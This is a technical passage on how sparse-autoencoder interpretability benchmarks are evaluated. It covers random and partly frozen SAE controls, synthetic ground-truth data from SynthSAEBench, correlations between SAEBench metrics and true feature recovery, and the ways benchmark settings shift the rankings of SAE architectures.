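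Controls like this expose bad metrics. The 2026 paper *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* applied several metrics to SAEs for an image model. One of them, CKNNA, measures whether two representations give each item the same neighbours. It gave an untrained SAE a higher score than the trained ones.

### A shuffled decoder and a random SAE

Chanin made two damaged versions of the 16,000-latent Gemma Scope SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. One keeps the encoder and shuffles the decoder's directions, so each latent fires as before but adds another latent's direction to the reconstruction. The other has random weights and a single threshold for all latents, which Chanin tuned to match the original's L0 of 125. Each figure is the average of three runs.

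| Test | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Autointerp | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| SCR, top-10 | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, top-10 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

(These scores aren't comparable with those from the audit's repeat runs, because Chanin used fewer datasets for sparse probing and SCR here, and only 200 latents for autointerp. Sae-probes also scores 0.075 higher than before, which those changes don't explain.)

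As expected, shuffling the decoder doesn't affect the two probing tests, and autointerp doesn't use the decoder either. An SAE with worthless reconstructions could therefore do well on all three. Conversely, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that an SAE can learn the right decoder direction while the matching encoder row almost never makes the latent fire, so evidence about the decoder is weak evidence about the encoder.

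SCR and TPP do use the decoder. After the shuffle, the directions they remove are unrelated to gender or profession, so both scores fall to about zero. The drop is clear for SCR, and Chanin says the same of TPP, but the original SAE's TPP score had a standard deviation of 0.029 over the three runs, and the drop of 0.042 would not be significant in an ordinary t-test.

The RAVEL score falls to 0.29, well below the score of about 0.5 for an edit that changes nothing. Because this test omits the reconstruction error, the model receives a meaningless vector in place of "Paris" and gives many wrong answers. This shows that RAVEL can detect a broken reconstruction, which is much easier than detecting whether country and language share latents.

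The random SAE scores lower than the original on all six tests. Its autointerp score of 0.694 is about what a judge would get by always answering "no" (0.71), so the descriptions apparently didn't help the judge.

But its probing scores are still about 0.74. The probing test searches 16,384 random directions for the few that best separate the classes. In 2,304 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and the direction that separates two classes is typically about 0.02, but for the best of 16,384 it should be about 0.08. Averaging over all the tokens in a text makes this weak signal easier to detect. If guessing scores 0.5, training accounts for only about a third of the original SAE's margin over guessing.

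### Training only part of an SAE

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* seems to reach a more troubling result. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, who also designed OrtSAE, compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

- In the frozen decoder baseline, the decoder directions keep their random starting values and only the encoder learns.
- In the frozen encoder baseline, the encoder weights keep their random starting values. Training adjusts only the decoder and the activation threshold.
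- In the soft-frozen decoder baseline, the decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. After every training step, the procedure pulls back any that have moved further. The encoder learns freely.

The experiments used SAEs with 73,728 latents on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B, and SAEs with 131,072 latents on layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. Every SAE was trained on 500 million tokens. The main experiments covered BatchTopK, JumpReLU and ReLU SAEs at L0 values from 80 to 320.

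According to the abstract, the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs on autointerp (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72), but these scores come from different baselines. The table lists each baseline separately for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 160, with scores averaged over three seeds.

| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
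|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.849 | 0.723 | 0.797 | 0.731 |
| RAVEL | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

The autointerp and RAVEL figures in the abstract come from the soft-frozen decoder, and the probing figure comes from the frozen decoder. No single baseline comes close to the trained SAE on every test. In the main experiments, at an L0 of 160 or more, the frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62 on RAVEL and the trained SAE scored 0.72 to 0.74. The frozen decoder's margin above 0.5 is between a third and a half of the trained SAE's.

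The frozen decoder in the table is also only partly random. Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so they tend to point along the axes where activations vary most. Drawing the directions uniformly instead lowered explained variance from 0.570 to 0.430 but changed the probing and RAVEL scores little.

The autointerp test covered 200 latents per SAE in a single run. Half of the 100 texts for each latent activated it, so guessing would score 0.5. The soft-frozen SAE averaged 0.88 (the abstract gives 0.87) and the trained one 0.90, a gap too small to detect with 200 latents. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. Some baseline latents had convincing descriptions, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals", but these examples came from the best-scoring latents in each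 sample.

The paper's own significance tests also suggest that "match" is too strong. For each metric, they cover 30 comparisons across both architectures, all three layers and two ways of drawing the random values. The trained SAE had significantly higher explained variance in all 30, and did significantly better on one-latent probing in 21 and on RAVEL in 20. Those 20 RAVEL results were all among the 24 comparisons with baselines that had a fully frozen half, and none of the six RAVEL comparisons with the soft-frozen decoder was significant. A test with three seeds can easily miss a real difference, so the comparisons without a significant result are weak evidence that the SAEs are equally good.

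On the other two layers, the trained BatchTopK SAE did hardly better on RAVEL than an edit that does nothing, scoring 0.512 on layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and 0.533 on Llama. The baselines scored between 0.48 and 0.52. The trained SAE may score low at layer 19 because the model has already copied facts about the city to later tokens, as it does with first letters.

### How much a soft-frozen decoder can learn

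A cosine of 0.8 sounds close to the starting direction, but it leaves considerable freedom. If $d_0$ is a latent's starting direction, training can turn it into

$$d = 0.8\,d_0 + 0.6\,u ,$$

where $u$ is any direction at right angles to $d_0$ and all three vectors have length one. The squared length of $d$ is $0.64 + 0.36 = 1$, so up to 36% of it can be learned.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature direction has less than a 1 in $10^{315}$ chance of lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any of the 73,728 starting directions. They conclude that the soft-frozen SAE's latents can't align with meaningful features except by luck. The calculation shows that a latent almost certainly can't point exactly at a given feature. But it can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any feature, nearly thirty times the typical overlap between random directions. In the absorption study,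 an ordinary SAE's main "starts with S" latent also had a cosine of roughly 0.6 with its letter's probe.

They also tried stricter limits. The table adds the fully trained SAE and the matching end point for these limits, a fully frozen decoder with uniformly drawn directions.

| Minimum cosine with the start | Squared length free to change | Explained variance | Sparse probing, k = 1 | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
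| 1 (frozen) | 0% | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 0.90 | 19% | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 36% | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No limit | All | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

Korznikov and colleagues stress that the probing and RAVEL scores change little between limits of 0.80 and 0.95, which they take as a sign that the tests can't certify learned directions. The first row suggests a different reading for RAVEL. Freeing just 10% of the squared length closes three-quarters of the gap between the frozen decoder and the trained SAE, so a small learned component seems to account for most of the trained SAE's advantage.

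The limit of 0.8 is based on the training of an ordinary JumpReLU SAE. After a tenth of its training, its decoder directions typically still had a cosine of about 0.8 with their starting values, while explained variance had reached 0.82, close to its final value of 0.86. A soft-frozen decoder can therefore move about as far as an ordinary decoder does in the first tenth of training. Karvonen and colleagues had found that many SAEBench scores are near their final values by then. The soft-frozen results probably reflect the same insensitivity to later training. This is a real weakness in the tests, but it is less alarming than random directions scoring as well as learned ones.

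### Why the two sets of controls disagree

Chanin describes the audit as complementary to *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* and does not dispute its results. Yet random weights lowered all six scores in the audit, while the partly random SAEs in *Sanity Checks* often came close to trained ones.

The results differ because the SAEs were trained to different extents. In Chanin's random SAE, only the threshold was fitted. An SAE with 73,728 latents and a frozen decoder still has about 170 million encoder weights, all trained on 500 million tokens. Sparse probing and autointerp use only the encoder, so freezing the decoder doesn't prevent training of the part they test. It is therefore not very surprising that a JumpReLU SAE with a frozen decoder scored 0.702 on one-latent probing at layer 12, against 0.704 for the fully trained version.

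The frozen encoder is a better control for these tests. With uniformly drawn weights, it scored 0.05 to 0.12 below the trained SAE on one-latent probing for both architectures on all three layers. Its score of 0.638 in the BatchTopK comparison is close to the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues got by probing raw coordinates of the residual stream. So sparse probing scores do depend on what the encoder learns, but the useful range of scores is narrow. If a new architecture leads by 0.03, that could be a large share of the difference the test can detect, or it could be noise.

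### SAEs on untrained language models

As another control, Karvonen and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 16,000 latents on layer 10 of two versions of Pythia-1B, the fully trained model and the same model before any training. SAEs on the trained model did much better on sparse probing and SCR, and slightly better on autointerp. On probing, SAEs on the untrained model did about as well as that model's raw residual stream, or worse.

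TPP scores, by contrast, were higher on the untrained model. Karvonen and colleagues warn against treating this as a fault in the test. They say comparing the models could be misleading because TPP measures changes in probe accuracy within one model, and probes on the untrained model start from a much lower accuracy.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs on trained and randomised Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. It found that autointerp and reconstruction scores were often similar for the two, even though their latents differed. Latents from the randomised models tended to fire on only one or a few distinct tokens, while those from the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

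Single-token latents might also help explain the TPP result. The lower starting accuracy makes the two models hard to compare, but it doesn't explain the untrained model's higher score, since a less accurate probe has less accuracy to lose. Perhaps a probe on an untrained model relies mainly on a few telltale words, such as "attorney", and zeroing a few single-token latents removes most of the information it uses. If so, TPP can give an SAE a high score for detecting words even when the model has learned nothing about professions.

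### What a score has to beat

The right control depends on which part of the SAE a test uses. For sparse probing, sae-probes and autointerp, it is an SAE with a random encoder and the same width and L0. For SCR and TPP, a fully random SAE scores about zero, so any clearly positive score beats it. A fully random SAE is too easy to beat on RAVEL, where it scores 0.29 and making no edit scores 0.5. A RAVEL score should beat 0.5 and the scores of SAEs with a frozen encoder or decoder, which reconstruct well enough to give the test something to edit.

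*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* proposes its three baselines as a routine check for new architectures. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training them on the same data as the new SAE, with several seeds where possible, and judging the gap on each metric separately instead of giving an overall pass or fail. Each of their SAEs took about 12 hours to train on an A100 graphics card, so adding the baselines would roughly quadruple the compute needed for one SAE. They did not test the baselines on SCR, TPP or absorption, so nobody yet knows how a partly trained SAE would do on those tests.

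A random control can also show that learned latents matter a great deal. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used SAE latents to match corresponding items in formal mathematics, knowledge graphs and other collections. The control was a random encoder with the same number of latents (131,072), the same sparsity and the same extra weight for rare latents. Before running it, the researchers decided that the SAE had to be significantly ahead on at least 12 of 16 comparisons. The SAE was ahead on 16 of the 17 they eventually ran, while the random encoder did worse than the model's raw activations on every task. On formal mathematics, the SAE led by 0.10 to 0.55 on a scale where 1 means the correct match always ranks first.

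## Checking the scores against known features in synthetic data

A random control can show that a score depends on what an SAE learned, but the score might still favour a worse SAE over a better one. Checking for that requires knowing which SAE is better, and nobody knows this for SAEs trained on a real language model. Synthetic activations make the check possible because the researcher chooses the feature directions, decides which features fire on each sample, and adds up their directions to produce the activation. The SAE trains only on these sums, and the researcher then compares its latents with the true features.

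SAE papers had often included small experiments of this kind, some with fewer than ten features, but each used its own data. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a larger standard version that anyone can reuse. Chanin then used it in the audit to test some of SAEBench's scores.

### How SynthSAEBench generates activations

The standard version has 16,384 features, each a direction of length one in a space of 768 dimensions. It produces each activation in four steps:

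1. Choose which features fire. The rates run from 40% of samples for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest, and weak random correlations make some features tend to fire together.
2. Apply a hierarchy. Of the features, 10,880 form 128 trees with four levels, and each feature above the bottom level has four children. A child can fire only if its parent does, as "dog" implies "animal". Two siblings, such as "dog" and "bird", never fire together.
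3. Give each active feature a strength, which averages between 4 and 5, and scale it by the parent's strength.
4. Add up the results.

In symbols, the activation is

$$a = \sum_i c_i d_i + b ,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $c_i$ is its strength (zero if it doesn't fire), and $b$ is a constant vector. About 34 features are active on an average sample.

With so many directions in 768 dimensions, a feature's closest neighbour has a cosine of about 0.15 with it on average, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would be about as crowded in Gemma-2-2B. (Their shortcut formula for this overlap, $\sqrt{\ln N / D}$ for $N$ features in $D$ dimensions, gives only 0.11. It seems to be missing a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, which would bring it to 0.16.)

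They recommend training SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of synthetic features, because they expect real SAEs to have fewer latents than a language model has features. Training one on 200 million samples takes 15 to 20 minutes on an H100, so it is quick to repeat each run with several seeds.

### Two measures of the truth

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures whether the SAE has learned the right directions. It pairs latents with features one to one, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity, and averages the absolute cosines:

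$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{pairs}} |w_j \cdot d_i| .$$

Here $L$ is the number of latents, $N$ the number of features, and $w_j$ the decoder direction of latent $j$. Take three latents and three features with these invented cosines:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Latent B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Latent C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

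The best pairing is latent A with feature 1, B with 2 and C with 3, so the MCC is (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.7)/3 = 0.70. Latent B is closer to feature 1 than to feature 2, but A is even closer to feature 1.

F1 measures whether latents fire on the right samples. Suppose a feature fires on 100 samples, and a latent fires on 120, including 80 of those 100. The latent's precision is 80/120, or 0.67, and its recall is 80/100, or 0.80. F1 is their harmonic mean, 0.73. The benchmark compares each latent with the feature closest to its decoder direction and averages F1 over all latents.

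*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* points out that a good decoder direction doesn't guarantee that a latent fires correctly, so both MCC and F1 are necessary. Chanin found that F1 falls as L0 rises for most architectures, because latents start to fire when their feature is absent, while MCC levels off or rises slightly.

### Which architectures recover the features

The benchmark's online documentation, Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench*, gives exact scores for five architectures at two L0 values. An L0 of 25 is about right for these SAEs because roughly 25 of the 4,096 most common features are active on a sample.

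| SAE | F1 at L0 25 | MCC at L0 25 | Explained variance at L0 25 | F1 at L0 20 | MCC at L0 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.879 | 0.793 | 0.779 | 0.860 | 0.746 |
| JumpReLU | 0.732 | 0.753 | 0.795 | 0.824 | 0.743 |
| BatchTopK | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.792 | 0.818 | 0.753 |
| Standard, with L1 penalty | 0.556 | 0.604 | 0.765 | 0.578 | 0.583 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.446 | 0.693 | 0.835 | 0.444 | 0.675 |

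At an L0 of 25, the Matryoshka SAE recovers features best on both F1 and MCC, although its reconstruction is the second worst, ahead of only the standard SAE's. Standard deviations across training seeds are below 0.005, so its lead of 0.147 on F1 is not noise. At an L0 of 20, however, that lead shrinks to 0.036, and BatchTopK is slightly ahead on MCC. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the Matryoshka SAE's decline at low L0 to latents that almost never fire.

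Matryoshka SAEs also do well on real language models despite weaker reconstruction, but the synthetic data suit their design unusually well. The 4,096 most common features all belong to the trees, whose levels contain 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192 features. The Matryoshka SAE's prefixes contain 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents, so the nesting nearly follows the hierarchy. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also changed the auxiliary loss to revive dead latents in each prefix separately. The Matryoshka SAE still led when they made the trees deeper and gave each feature two children, so it doesn't need an exact match between levels and prefixes, though a fairly regular hierarchy may still help it.

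A logistic-regression probe trained on the activations had an average F1 of 0.974, higher than any SAE in the comparison. The probe was trained with labels, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned its threshold for each feature. An SAE latent counts as firing whenever its activation is above zero, so poor thresholds could account for some of the gap.

An MCC of 0.793 is also closer to the practical maximum than it looks. In the comments on *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (2026), Chanin describes training a decoder with 4,096 directions on the exact activations of the true features, which gave an MCC of only about 0.87. When a decoder has fewer directions than there are features, training for reconstruction leads it to mix some of the missing features into the directions it has, which turns them away from the true ones.

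### How Matching Pursuit fits superposition noise

Matching Pursuit SAEs have the best reconstruction in the table but the worst F1. They have no separate encoder. In each of k steps, they find the latent whose direction best fits what remains of the activation and subtract its contribution.

To find out why Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct so well, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept the number of features fixed and varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As the overlap grew, Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance even though their MCC and F1 scores fell, while the other architectures explained less. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that Matching Pursuit fits superposition noise, the accidental overlap between directions, and doesn't need to find the true features to reconstruct well.

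As a rough calculation, suppose the remaining error points in a random direction. In 768 dimensions, the closest of 4,096 random directions has a cosine of about 0.14 with it. Subtracting that component removes $0.14^2$, or about 2%, of the squared error. In 256 dimensions, the cosine is about 0.24, and the same step removes about 6%. When there are many latents relative to the number of dimensions, at least one nearly always reduces the error, even if the feature it represents is absent. An ordinary encoder computes all its latents from the activation at once, so it has less opportunity to select latents that happen to fit the remaining error.

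The result is a clear reason not to choose architectures by reconstruction alone. It may also help explain why simple encoders have been so hard to outperform, though that is more speculative.

### Do SAEBench's scores follow the truth?

For the audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the synthetic activations, using the five architectures in the table at seven L0 values from 15 to 45. Chanin also built a perfect oracle, whose decoder contains the 4,096 most common true directions and whose encoder outputs their exact activations. Its MCC and F1 are both 1.

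Three of SAEBench's tests have synthetic versions:

- Sparse probing uses 92 tasks. Some ask whether one feature is firing, and others whether a combination is, such as feature 17 together with feature 1,098. The combinations stand for human concepts that don't match a single feature. A model might represent the letter L, for example, as "capital L or lowercase l".
- TPP uses 60 groups of four siblings from the trees in place of professions.
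- SCR uses 9 to 12 pairs of features from different trees in place of profession and gender.

Autointerp needs real text and RAVEL needs a real language model to edit, so this method can't check either of them.

The table gives rank correlations between each score and the two measures of truth across the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin counts a test as successful if it correlates with either measure. Every row uses features from the 4,096 that the SAEs should have learned.

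| Test | Setting | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, one feature | k = 1 | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| Probing, one feature | k = 16 | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Probing, combinations | k = 1 | +0.48 | +0.47 |
| Probing, combinations | k = 16 | +0.87 | +0.51 |
| TPP | top-10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | top-500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | top-10 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR | top-100 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
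| SCR | top-500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing scores correlate reasonably well with MCC, even though the test ignores the decoder. Like MCC, probing tolerates latents that fire too often. Probing scores for single features outside the 4,096, used as a negative control, had correlations with MCC of only 0.01 to 0.23.

However, probing saturates with k = 16, where accuracy on single features exceeds 0.99 for almost every trained SAE even though their MCCs range from 0.56 to 0.79. Saturation is probably less of a problem in SAEBench, where k is at most 5 and the labels are much noisier than exact feature firings. The public SAEs in the audit's repeat runs scored only 0.70 to 0.87 on the original test.

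The correlations are also good partly because the SAEs vary widely in quality. At the two L0 values in the documentation, the standard SAEs have an MCC of about 0.6, Matching Pursuit about 0.7, and the other three architectures between 0.74 and 0.80. A test that ranked the standard and Matching Pursuit SAEs lowest could get a fairly good correlation even if it ordered the rest almost at random. The synthetic result is therefore compatible with the audit's finding that probing is poor at distinguishing variants of one architecture.

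At the usual top-10 setting, TPP has no correlation with MCC and a clearly negative correlation with F1, so SAEs whose latents fire more accurately tend to score worse. At top-500, its correlation with MCC reaches 0.60, which would be a success if the correlation weren't even higher, at 0.71, on groups of features outside the 4,096. Chanin suspects that TPP responds to latents that mix learned features with unlearned ones.

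The case against SCR is more complicated because its correlation with MCC depends on how many latents are zeroed. The correlation is 0.65 at top-10, about as good as that of one-latent probing, but falls to −0.31 at top-50 and −0.64 at top-500. Zeroing 500 latents removes 12% of the 4,096-latent SAE used here but less than 1% of one with 65,000, so I would not expect the exact top-500 figure to carry over. The more damaging result comes from the setting where SCR does best.

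At top-10, SCR ranks the perfect oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin doesn't establish why, but there are at least two plausible reasons. The oracle keeps the unwanted feature in a single latent, so most of the ten latents the test zeroes must represent something else, and removing them could damage the signal the probe needs. The unwanted feature may also have child features outside the 4,096, for which the oracle has no latents. These stay in the reconstruction error that SCR adds back, whereas a trained SAE with mixed latents may remove some of them. Either way, an SAE can score higher on SCR by having less accurate latents. SCR's correlation with MCC at top-10 also changes considerably on variant synthetic models.

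### An experiment in which TopK wins

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a synthetic experiment that produced nearly the opposite ranking. Korznikov and colleagues trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs on sums of independent random features, and gave each SAE exactly as many latents as there were features. They measured recovery by finding the closest latent to each true feature.

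When all the features fired equally often, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features. With uneven firing rates, which are more realistic, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9%.

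The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | SynthSAEBench | *Sanity Checks* |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 768 | 100 |
| True features | 16,384 | 3,200 |
| Cosine with the closest neighbour | 0.15 | About 0.36, for random directions |
| SAE width | 4,096 | 3,200 |
| Relations between features | Trees and weak correlations | None |
| Firing rates | 0.05% to 40% | 0.0003% to 6.3% |
| Measure of recovery | Average cosine of matched pairs | Share of features with a close latent |

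Some of these differences make the percentages in *Sanity Checks* look worse. Its features overlap far more, so they are harder to separate. Its measure also gives no credit for a near miss. In the small example above, the MCC is 0.70, but only one feature in three has a latent with a cosine above 0.8. MCC also averages over only 4,096 pairs, so the 12,288 features without a partner don't lower it. If every feature counted, an SAE with 4,096 latents could recover at most a quarter of SynthSAEBench's features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, also notes that a recovery percentage depends on how one matches latents to features.

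Counting every feature equally also gives a lot of weight to rare ones. Korznikov and colleagues found that the SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common features. Given the experiment's firing rates, if an SAE recovered exactly the most common 8% of features, those would account for about 55% of all firings, and the most common 43% would account for about 99%. An SAE that recovers 8% of features still misses a great deal, but counting features equally understates how useful it is.

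None of this explains why the order of the architectures changes. Dimensions and correlations can't be the whole answer, because Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four architectures on SynthSAEBench's own data. They report the average cosine between each true feature and its closest latent:

| SAE | k = 20 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 |
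| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 |

TopK again ranks first and Matryoshka last. If these averages cover all 16,384 features, TopK's scores are too high for an SAE with 4,096 latents, because each latent would have to point close to about four nearly perpendicular features. The SAEs were therefore probably wider than Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend. A wider SAE has to find the rare features as well as learn the common ones cleanly.

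Differences in training are another likely cause. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjusted the JumpReLU settings and the Matryoshka auxiliary loss to suit their data, while Korznikov and colleagues reused the hyperparameters from their own experiment. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also left plain TopK out of their comparison. The obvious next experiment is to train all the architectures at both widths, with equal tuning, and report both measures of recovery.

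Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of active latents in every sample, which leaves less room for alternative solutions in training. They also call its advantage an artefact of the simplified data, because partly random TopK SAEs were competitive with trained ones on a real language model. That comparison casts doubt on the real-model tests, but it doesn't measure whether TopK recovers more true features than other architectures in a real model.

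The two groups do agree that good reconstruction is poor evidence of recovery. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, reports an extreme example from another synthetic setup, where SAEs from 200 training runs reconstructed the data almost perfectly but none recovered the full set of features. The median cosine between a feature and its closest latent was 0.5 to 0.7, well short of the required 0.95. However, these SAEs used about ten times as many latents per sample as there were active features, so the result is weak evidence about properly sparse SAEs.

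### Linear features by construction

The main objection to all these experiments is that the data follow the assumptions behind SAEs, including that every feature is a single direction. A real model may represent some concepts as curves or regions in several dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this and the possibility of "unknown unknowns" that nobody has thought to include. They also don't know how many features, how much correlation or how deep a hierarchy would be realistic.

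The SynthSAEBench paper describes its benchmark as a lower-bound test. When an SAE fails on a language model, its defenders can argue that the model's features aren't linear. They can't argue that here because the synthetic features are linear, and an architecture that fails under the conditions it was designed for is unlikely to work under worse ones. The paper recommends using the benchmark to develop and diagnose designs, then testing the promising ones on real models.

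This answers the objection about linearity well, but it does less to resolve the uncertainty about the other settings. Synthetic data can be easier than a real model in one respect and harder in another. In the 100-dimensional experiment, the features were perfectly linear but very crowded, and BatchTopK recovered almost none of them. That result may reflect the crowding more than how BatchTopK would do on a language model with thousands of dimensions.

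Passing the test is even weaker evidence. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Chanin describes having Claude Opus 4.6 run experiments in a loop to improve SAEs on the benchmark. Within about two days, F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.97, matching the supervised probe, and MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84. One improvement was an encoder that makes a first estimate, then corrects it once based on what it failed to reconstruct. A commenter reported an F1 of 0.989 with a different method. Chanin suspects that the search overfit this synthetic model, and the new encoder seemed to break on real language models at its original setting. At weaker settings, SAEBench scores were too noisy to show whether it helped, and Chanin estimated that properly testing one such change could cost more than $1,000 in compute.

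## How benchmark settings change the rankings

Changing one setting of a test can reverse the order of two SAEs. The repeat runs in Chanin's audit contain a clear case. Chanin ran SCR five times on each of two Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The average scores depend heavily on top-N, the number of latents that the test sets to zero:

| Top-N | 16,000 latents | 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|
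| 5 | 0.215 | 0.114 |
| 10 | 0.287 | 0.174 |
| 20 | 0.363 | 0.263 |
| 50 | 0.410 | 0.349 |
| 100 | 0.347 | 0.364 |
| 500 | 0.302 | 0.351 |

The narrower SAE leads by 0.10 when the test removes the top 20 latents, but the wider one leads by 0.05 when it removes the top 500, which is slightly more than reseed noise can explain. The narrower SAE's score peaks at 50 latents, probably because the test has by then removed the latents for the unwanted concept and starts removing ones that the probe needs.

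### How many latents a test may use

The same table helps explain why SCR falls with width. Five latents are the same share of the narrower SAE as 20 are of the wider one, and at those settings the wider SAE scores higher, 0.263 against 0.215. For this pair, the decline at a fixed top-N can be explained entirely by concepts being split over more latents, each clean enough to remove. This is only one pair, however, and the two SAEs may differ in L0. A person who can inspect only 20 latents should still prefer the narrower SAE, but an automatic procedure without that limit has less reason to.

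Karvonen and colleagues found that the order of their seven architectures on SCR and TPP was consistent from 5 to 50 latents but did not hold at 500. Their main results use 20 latents, whereas Chanin treats 10 as standard, so it matters which of the audit's objections apply at 20.

SCR scores also decline during training at top-20. The scores of the two BatchTopK SAEs fell by 0.065 and 0.070 per billion tokens, at least as fast as at top-10. Among the similar Matryoshka variants, training seeds account for 68% of the variance at top-20, compared with 45% at top-10. On synthetic data, the correlation with the true features is positive at 20 or fewer latents and negative at 50 or more. The perfect oracle ranked poorly at top-10, but Chanin gives no figure for top-20.

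TPP is noisy at top-20, and it probably also gives higher scores to SAEs whose latents fire less accurately. Its correlation with F1 on synthetic data was −0.69 at top-10 and −0.57 at top-100, so a positive correlation at top-20 would be surprising.

The correlation of −0.4 between sparse probing at k = 1 and k = 10 on the Matryoshka variants is weak evidence of a real conflict, since two random orderings of four items disagree at least that much 37.5% of the time. The sae-probes results are a better reason for caution. Different training seeds ranked the variants fairly consistently at k = 1 and k = 5, with an average correlation of 0.67, but at k = 2 the average was −0.07. There is no obvious reason for k = 2 to be so much less consistent than both k = 1 and k = 5, so some of the apparent reliability at those two settings may be luck.

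A less obvious autointerp setting is how much each latent counts. SAEBench samples latents uniformly, but some contribute far more to the reconstruction than others. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measure a latent's dominance, which is its average share of the total activation on a token. In the median SAE they tested, the ten latents that fired most often supplied 7.8% of the activation, and in some SAEs they supplied more than 30%. The most dominant latents were also less interpretable and more redundant than the rest.

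A uniform sample of 1,000 latents from an SAE with 65,000 has only about a 14% chance of including at least one of those top ten. Dominance tends to be higher in sparser SAEs, so counting latents by dominance might reduce the advantage that a low L0 usually has on autointerp.

### How the probe is trained

SCR scores depend on the batch size (the number of examples per update) used to train the biased probe. In the 2024 study that introduced the test, Karvonen and colleagues found that large batches on Gemma-2-2B produced a probe with less than 55% accuracy on gender, which leaves too little gender signal to distinguish between SAEs. Smaller batches gave a more even mixture of the two signals, while a high learning rate made the mixture vary from run to run.

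Chanin tested four batch sizes on synthetic data. The correlation between SCR and MCC, which measures how well an SAE recovers the true directions, was 0.72 with batches of 8, 0.79 with 16 (SAEBench's default), 0.70 with 32 and 0.54 with 64. The default did best, but all four figures come from one random draw of nine SCR tasks. Over three draws, the average correlation at batch size 16 was 0.64. The other two draws must have averaged about 0.57, hardly better than the 0.54 for batches of 64, so the choice of tasks seems to matter about as much as the batch size.

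### Which data the test uses

Two versions of sparse probing rank the same two Gemma Scope SAEs differently. On SAEBench's original test, which has 35 tasks from five datasets, the narrower SAE leads at k = 1 by 0.756 to 0.722. On sae-probes, which has 113 datasets, both score 0.763. The tests also differ in which tokens they use and how they train the probe, so the datasets may not fully explain the difference. The 0.034 gap on the original test is many times the uncertainty in the two five-run averages, but reseeding a test does not change its datasets, so a very repeatable score can still depend on which five were chosen.

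This is a familiar problem with benchmarks. Chanin cites earlier work in which model rankings on SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, changed substantially depending on which tasks were averaged.

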